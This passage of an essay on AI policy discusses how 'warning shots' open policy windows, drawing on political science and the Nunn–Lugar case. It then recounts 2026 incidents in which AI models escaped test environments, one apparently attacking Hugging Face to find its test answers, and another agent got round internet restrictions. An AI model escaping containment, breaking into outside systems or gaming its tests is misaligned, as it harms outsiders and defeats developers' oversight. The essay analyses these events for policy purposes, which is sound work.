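The American-Chinese dialogue, announced the same week, is the only one of these efforts that includes a second government. The two governments used different names for it, with Beijing's statement calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Its planned channel for incident warnings resembles the second stage of MIRI's path, and the sharing of testing practice might help inspectors later. But the dialogue doesn't commit either country to limit training, disclose its chips or admit an inspector.

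MIRI's third stage, the negotiation of verifiable limits, would require both governments to accept in principle that superintelligence should be restrained. Trump rejected that principle outright in his November speech in Shenzhen. A later president could reverse his position, and officials who had used the channel for a few years would then at least know whom to contact.

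## Warning shots and policy windows

The president rejects any restraint on superintelligence, and almost nobody in power wants the treaties and safety laws that some people are drafting. Many of the drafters hope that a warning shot will change this. A warning shot is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger clearly enough that it could change what decision-makers do. The policies have to be ready beforehand, because the political opening after an incident may last only weeks. Political scientists have studied such openings for decades, and at least one group of experts has used one very well. This strategy was also tested in practice in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's computers.

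### How an event opens a window

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments suddenly adopt ideas they have ignored for years. He described three streams that mostly run independently of one another:

- problems, which are conditions that officials have come to think they must do something about, often after a crisis
- policies, which are proposals that specialists draft and revise, sometimes long before anyone in power wants them
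- politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups

In Kingdon's account, a policy window is a short time in which a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics can come together, allowing a policy that was out of reach to pass. Someone usually has to connect them by persuading officials that a particular proposal solves the problem they are worried about. The window closes when attention moves on, when officials feel they have done enough, or when nobody has a workable proposal. Specialists who start drafting after the crisis are therefore often too late. Another risk is that advocates attach the proposals they already have to whatever crisis comes along, whether or not the two fit.

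Thomas Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents as focusing events. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, the harm falls mainly on one place or community, and officials learn of it at about the same time as the public. Birkland found that an event's effect depends heavily on which groups are organised to respond. After an oil spill, environmental groups try to draw attention to the issue while oil companies try to limit it. We should expect the same contest after an AI incident, and AI companies have far more money than their critics.

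Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. They measure how critical it is by how much the probability of the outcome changes over the period and how long the effect lasts compared with the period itself. Suppose Congress debates an AI safety law for six months after an incident, the chance that it passes rises from 5% to 35%, and the law would last thirty years. The probability has changed by 30 percentage points, and the effect would last 60 times as long as the debate. If a company instead responds to a month of criticism by pausing its training for two weeks, the effect lasts about half as long as the criticism.

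A juncture can also end without change, if decision-makers had a real choice and kept things as they were. A large change in probability doesn't show that preparation was worthwhile. If the law would have had a 33% chance of passing without advance drafting, the drafting added only two percentage points.

### Nunn–Lugar

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but it raised doubts about who would control the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, which were spread over several republics. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, visited Moscow soon afterwards and came back alarmed. He and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed to let the president spend $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. They withdrew the proposal in mid-November, as Americans were worried about their own economy and unenthusiastic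 about foreign aid.

Around this time, researchers at Harvard finished *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Campbell, Carter, Miller and Zraket, 1991), a study of what could happen to the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons as the country fell apart. Ashton Carter briefed Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar on 19 November. Two days later, Nunn and Lugar made the case to a bipartisan group of senators over breakfast. Their new proposal allowed up to $400 million of the defence budget to be spent on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8 before the end of the month, and President Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

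All three of Kingdon's streams were present. The coup supplied the problem, the Harvard study helped supply the policy, and the politics changed once Nunn and Lugar presented the money as self-defence instead of charity. But the preparation was less specific than the story suggests. Although Carter and his colleagues had studied the control of nuclear weapons for years, they wrote about the Soviet break-up only when it was already happening. The case is better evidence for having experts available than for having a proposal written in advance.

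The law let the government redirect existing money but provided no new funds, and spending was slow at first. But the programme grew, and by the end of 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up the nuclear weapons on their territory. The cooperation that followed from a window of about four months lasted more than twenty years. Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining work soon afterwards.

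An AI law would face harder conditions than Nunn–Lugar did. Moscow wanted the help, the cost was small, and no wealthy industry stood to lose from it. Nunn–Lugar is also famous because it worked, and we rarely hear about the many other groups that have presumably prepared for crises that never came or that changed nothing.

### Reasons for doubt

The COVID-19 pandemic is the most common counterexample. In early 2021, Nate Soares urged effective altruists to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks, as a practice run for AI. One obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Few researchers do this work and little money depends on it. In 2022, Soares concluded that the movement had achieved approximately nothing. If governments wouldn't restrict this research after a pandemic that killed millions,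 he argued, they wouldn't restrict AI, where the economic pressure to continue is enormous and the danger is harder to see. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, reported in August 2025 that the research continued largely unrestricted worldwide, although the American government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

Critics of this argument point out that governments did act on the September 11 attacks, the Y2K bug and near-Earth asteroids. One British reader who worked on policy during the pandemic found it surprisingly easy to have an impact. Another reader noted that American campaigners often plan for six to ten years of work to pass a major law, so it was too early to judge after less than two years.

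COVID-19 is also only one case. Suppose we think it equally likely that governments respond well to half of all clear warnings or to only 5% of them. A single failure lowers the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to about 34%. Soares's defenders reply that ordinary competence isn't enough, because controlling AGI is harder than anything governments have done before. That is a good objection to relying on a warning shot to bring about a worldwide halt, but a weak objection to relying on one to pass a law that makes companies report accidents.

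Gwern's *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* raises a different problem, which is that "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw about an event. When an AI system misbehaves without doing serious harm, a worried person sees a near miss and a sceptic sees a bug to patch. People who promise to worry once there is a warning shot are therefore promising only to worry once something worries them. His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in 2023. People found the threats funny because the chatbot couldn't carry them out. Each harmless failure makes the next one seem more normal, which is also why investigators of major accidents so often find a series of warnings that everyone had got used to.

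A partial remedy is to say beforehand what would count as a warning shot. For example, a government could promise to formally review its AI laws if a model leaves its test environment and breaks into an outside company's computers. The government might still do nothing useful, but it would have a harder time dismissing the incident as unimportant.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, considers it callous to hope for a disaster and doubts one would help. She imagines an AI that runs equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it decides this would reduce suffering. The hospitals report the deaths separately. One blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and lawyers suggest other causes to protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are debating whether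 doctors should have kept the patients alive.

Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. ChatGPT was a warning to her because she knew the arguments about whether a machine could learn language and what it would imply if one did. Within months she left her job and started PauseAI US. She concludes that campaigners should spend their time persuading the public now, whether or not a warning shot is coming. This advice fits Kingdon's account quite well, since a proposal needs political support as well as a crisis. It conflicts with preparing for a policy window only when the same people must choose between drafting laws and winning supporters.

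### When a warning speeds things up

An incident can also make people want more AI. The essay *Warning Shots* cites the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 as an event that changed American institutions. The United States responded by founding NASA and spending far more on science and technology. A government that sees a rival's AI do something frightening may likewise decide to build a better one.

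The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the hypothetical example of a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon. AI companies might then argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that governments must let them hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. The supplement also predicts that any clear disaster would come from a fairly weak AI, since a superintelligence wouldn't make clumsy mistakes that people could survive and learn from. Politicians might therefore pass laws about weak systems and ignore stronger ones.

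Preparation can be valuable even if an incident could do harm overall. Suppose an incident has a 30% chance of leading to rules that lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, and a 20% chance of starting a rush that raises it by six. On average, the incident would lower the risk by 0.3 points. If preparation raised the chance of the rules to 40% and cut the chance of the rush to 15%, the incident would lower the risk by 1.1 points. In this invented example, 0.5 points of the improvement come from making the rules more likely and 0.3 from making the rush less likely.

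### What might make an incident change policy

Some advocates of a halt have graded possible incidents by whether they would come early enough, happen suddenly, surprise people, have an obvious link to AI, and turn the public against AI development. An AI-assisted pandemic would be shocking, but investigators might never prove that AI had helped, and governments might respond by buying more AI for medical research.

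Attacks on infrastructure would be easier to trace, though people may get used to them gradually. The attention an attack gets seems to depend more on how much it disrupts everyday life than on how serious it is technically. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the southeastern United States, never reached the pipeline's controls, but it caused fuel shortages and led the White House to get involved. Attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015 and 2016 were more sophisticated but got little attention outside the security profession.

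Others are more hopeful. AI companies replace their models often, and the models are very good at some things and poor at others, so a misaligned model may try something drastic too early and fail in public. Politicians may also need less persuasion than usual because an AI catastrophe would threaten them personally. As a precedent, governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had tested one.

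The supplement's precedent for a strong response is the invasion of Iraq. Members of the American government who already wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein used the September 11 attacks to justify the invasion, though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if enough of them already wanted a ban. The precedent is also discouraging, because it shows that a prepared group can get a bad policy adopted.

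### What forecasters expect

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked forecasters how various events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They surveyed eight generalists, nearly all with official "superforecaster" status for their record of accurate predictions, and a group of experts worried about existential risk. The generalists' estimates averaged 0.25% and the experts' 16.8% before they considered any particular event. The table shows how many times higher the estimates became, on average, if a given event happened.

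| Event | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people in a country from voting, travelling or using their money | 13.4 (8 people) | 1.9 (5 people) |
| By 2030, a costly incident leads developers or experts to conclude that a leading company's AI behaved deceptively | 3.2 (8 people) | 1.1 (5 people) |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power, for example by hacking or copying itself | 2.4 (8 people) | 1.4 (5 people) |
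| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat | 23.2 (7 people) | Not asked |

One forecaster accounts for nearly all of the 13.4. They gave the event only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. On average, the other seven wouldn't have changed theirs. A single strong opinion also affects the 23.2. With samples this small, we can conclude little more from the table than that some forecasters would be much more worried after such events.

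In *Conditional Trees*, experts thought extinction more likely after a warning shot. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, when the shock might lead people to act. One reason is that a warning shot is evidence that AI was dangerous all along, so the experts' view doesn't show that warning shots make the world more dangerous.

Suppose we are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, with a 30% risk of extinction and a 60% chance of a warning shot, or in a safe one, with a 2% risk and a 10% chance. Suppose too that a warning shot always leads people to cut the risk by a third. A forecaster should then put the risk at about 17% after seeing a warning shot and about 11% after seeing none. The forecast is higher after a warning shot even though the warning shot lowers the risk in both worlds.

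The institute's researchers replied that the samples were small and that this event might be especially hard to recover from. They added that worried participants in another of their studies would have become less worried after a series of incidents that killed many people or did great damage, mostly because they expected society to respond.

That study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theory but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. One of the best questions the participants found was whether, by 2030, evaluators would discover abilities such as self-copying and avoiding shutdown. But the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.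 A warning shot therefore seems unlikely to settle the argument, though a law can pass without everyone agreeing about the risk of extinction.

### Incidents that changed little

By July 2026, several possible warning shots had occurred. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes four and criticizes the authorities for largely ignoring them.

| When it became known | Incident | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
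| November 2025 | GTG-1002, a Chinese state hacking group, used Anthropic's coding tool for 80–90% of the work in several successful operations | Front-page news, then a congressional hearing that also dealt with quantum and cloud computing |
| Early to mid-2026 | An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records | Little coverage |
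| April 2026 | Anthropic's model Mythos escaped its test environment and posted on public web pages | Little notice of the escape, which Anthropic described deep in a 244-page document |
| 1 July 2026 | The security firm Sysdig reported JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware attacker to rely on AI from start to finish | Little notice outside specialist publications |

The Mexican case is striking because it had real victims. The attacker stole tax records and the records of people who had suffered domestic violence, and took control of the systems that run one state's computers. But a Washington policymaker could easily have missed it because the details came from small security firms, not Anthropic.

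Mythos is a more complicated case than the essay suggests. The escape drew little attention, and a simulated user had told the model to attempt it. But Mythos's skill at hacking alarmed officials. Kahn and Forlini (2026) write in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the model's release began a marked shift in the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI. A demonstration of ability that harmed no one therefore influenced the government more than a real attack on nine Mexican agencies did.

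### July 2026

Hugging Face runs the leading online repository of AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and said it had called in the police. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing both for hacking ability with some of their safeguards reduced.

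According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, the models began to break out of their test environment around 9 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, apparently to find the answers to their test. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, after Hugging Face had stopped the attack and announced it. Covino and colleagues call this the first known case in which an AI system, acting against its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out an entire attack.

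Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the incident a turning point. It was less surprising to people inside the company. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, notes that OpenAI had disclosed earlier escapes the day before its announcement, and cites an employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" internally. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Meta also disclosed a case on 6 August.

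*What Makes a Warning Shot?* offers two explanations for why this incident drew attention when earlier ones hadn't. It made a good story, and the AI companies said it mattered. Birkland's list supports this, since the event was sudden and unusual, had an identifiable victim, and reached officials and the public at the same time. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge gave Kahn and Forlini another explanation. He thought the incident might not lead to regulation by itself, but it came only a few months after Mythos, and regulators now had enough examples to see a trend. If he is right, the earlier warnings did have some effect.

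### What was already under way

Much of what happened after the incident had started earlier. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The order said it didn't create a licensing system. Later that week, the government put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls two weeks later. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 Sol until 9 July. The White House was already considering an industry body that would set standards for AI companies.

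The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is another example. An FTC official confirmed it to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. California, Illinois and New York already had laws on advanced AI. Someone who looked only at headline dates would overestimate how much the incident changed.

### What followed

The quickest political response came on 22 July, one day after OpenAI's announcement, when Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build the means to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Legislators can hardly write such a bill overnight, so they had presumably prepared most of it beforehand, as we would expect from Kingdon's account. In *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands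 Urgent Congressional Oversight*, published by Tech Policy Press, the consumer group Public Citizen called for immediate hearings.

On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

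The companies made larger changes, but most were temporary. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. It started that run ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On 3 September, about six weeks after its announcement, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated at the "Critical" level for cyber risk. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, so the company had become more careful about access, but it was still building more capable models.

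Later in September, OpenAI went further and paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. It said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

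These decisions had causes beyond the events of July. According to the Press Trust of India, the immediate cause of the pause was another agent, which got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The series of incidents seems to have changed the company's behaviour more than any single incident did.

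OpenAI's public position also changed. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had asked for more regulation in July, but in September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Companies sometimes ask for rules that suit them, and calling for legislation commits a company to little until there is a bill to support or oppose.

### How much lasted

None of these responses had created a new legal duty for AI companies. The Kill Switch Act was only a proposal, and the inquiries could at most lead to a duty later. The White House accord was voluntary, and the companies could end their pauses whenever they chose. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state finalised it in the spring, months before the attack.

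The state laws might not help much if a similar incident happened again. Covino and colleagues think the July incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York law. Even when a company must report, it can send little more than a summary. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also cites the incident as evidence that companies should have to share more information. Requiring companies to report escapes during internal testing would be a modest reform clearly connected to what happened, and its absence is probably the clearest sign of how little the policy window had produced.

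By December 2026, less than five months had passed since the attack. That is enough time to see that a two-week pause didn't last, but not to judge the inquiries or OpenAI's new position. Nunn and Lugar passed their law less than a month after the Harvard briefing, but many reforms have taken years. Capoccia and Kelemen's second measure can't be applied until we know what, if anything, the period produced.

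The incident was also a poor opportunity for the most ambitious proposals. The nonprofit ControlAI renewed its call for an international ban on superintelligence, and MIRI's draft treaty had been available since the previous November. The problem was visible, but the American president opposed such a ban, and more drafting wouldn't have won the political support it lacked.

### Conflicting lessons

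*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, Lawfare, 2026) argues that both AI enthusiasts and people worried about extinction accepted OpenAI's flattering version of events, in which the models were so capable that they broke out. In Klonick's view, OpenAI reduced its own safeguards, set up its test badly and harmed an outsider. Security experts said similar things. Dan Guido of the firm Trail of Bits called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off."

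Klonick worries that this story leads to the wrong laws. A kill switch is meant for a machine that is too powerful, but the incident revealed a lack of outside oversight, reporting duties and clear liability. Bad rules are also hard to replace. Websites still show cookie notices that hardly anyone finds useful, because replacing the rules would take more political effort than introducing them did. Klonick would instead require incident reports, independent audits, security standards for internal tests, and compensation for harmed outsiders.

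This is persuasive about what Congress should do first, but less so as a complete explanation. Three companies found that their models had broken into outside systems, and in September another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions after the company had strengthened its controls. Poor containment and capable models can both be part of the cause. The companies may all have been careless, but carelessness becomes more dangerous as models get better at finding what their developers overlooked.

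Others drew lessons that could speed up AI development. Hugging Face had tried to use leading American models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Kahn and Forlini that the United States should therefore support open models able to compete with China's. An article from the think tank CEPA warned against hasty laws that could delay the models defenders need. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier went further, arguing that attempts at control are futile and that policy should turn to defence.

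Robert Trager of Oxford thought governments were more likely to restrict open models, but would then have to provide cyber defence for organisations that could no longer use those models to protect themselves. Better defence would have helped Hugging Face whichever policy governments chose. It would do less to stop a model from sabotaging its own developer's research. A government that concluded from the events of July that stronger cyber defence was the only response needed might fund a faster AI race.

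Klonick recommends many of the same reforms as Covino and colleagues, although they disagree about how alarming the models are. Both want incident reporting that covers models still inside the company, as the models in July were. Campaigners could prepare detailed rules like these for the next incident without first convincing legislators that superintelligence might kill everyone.
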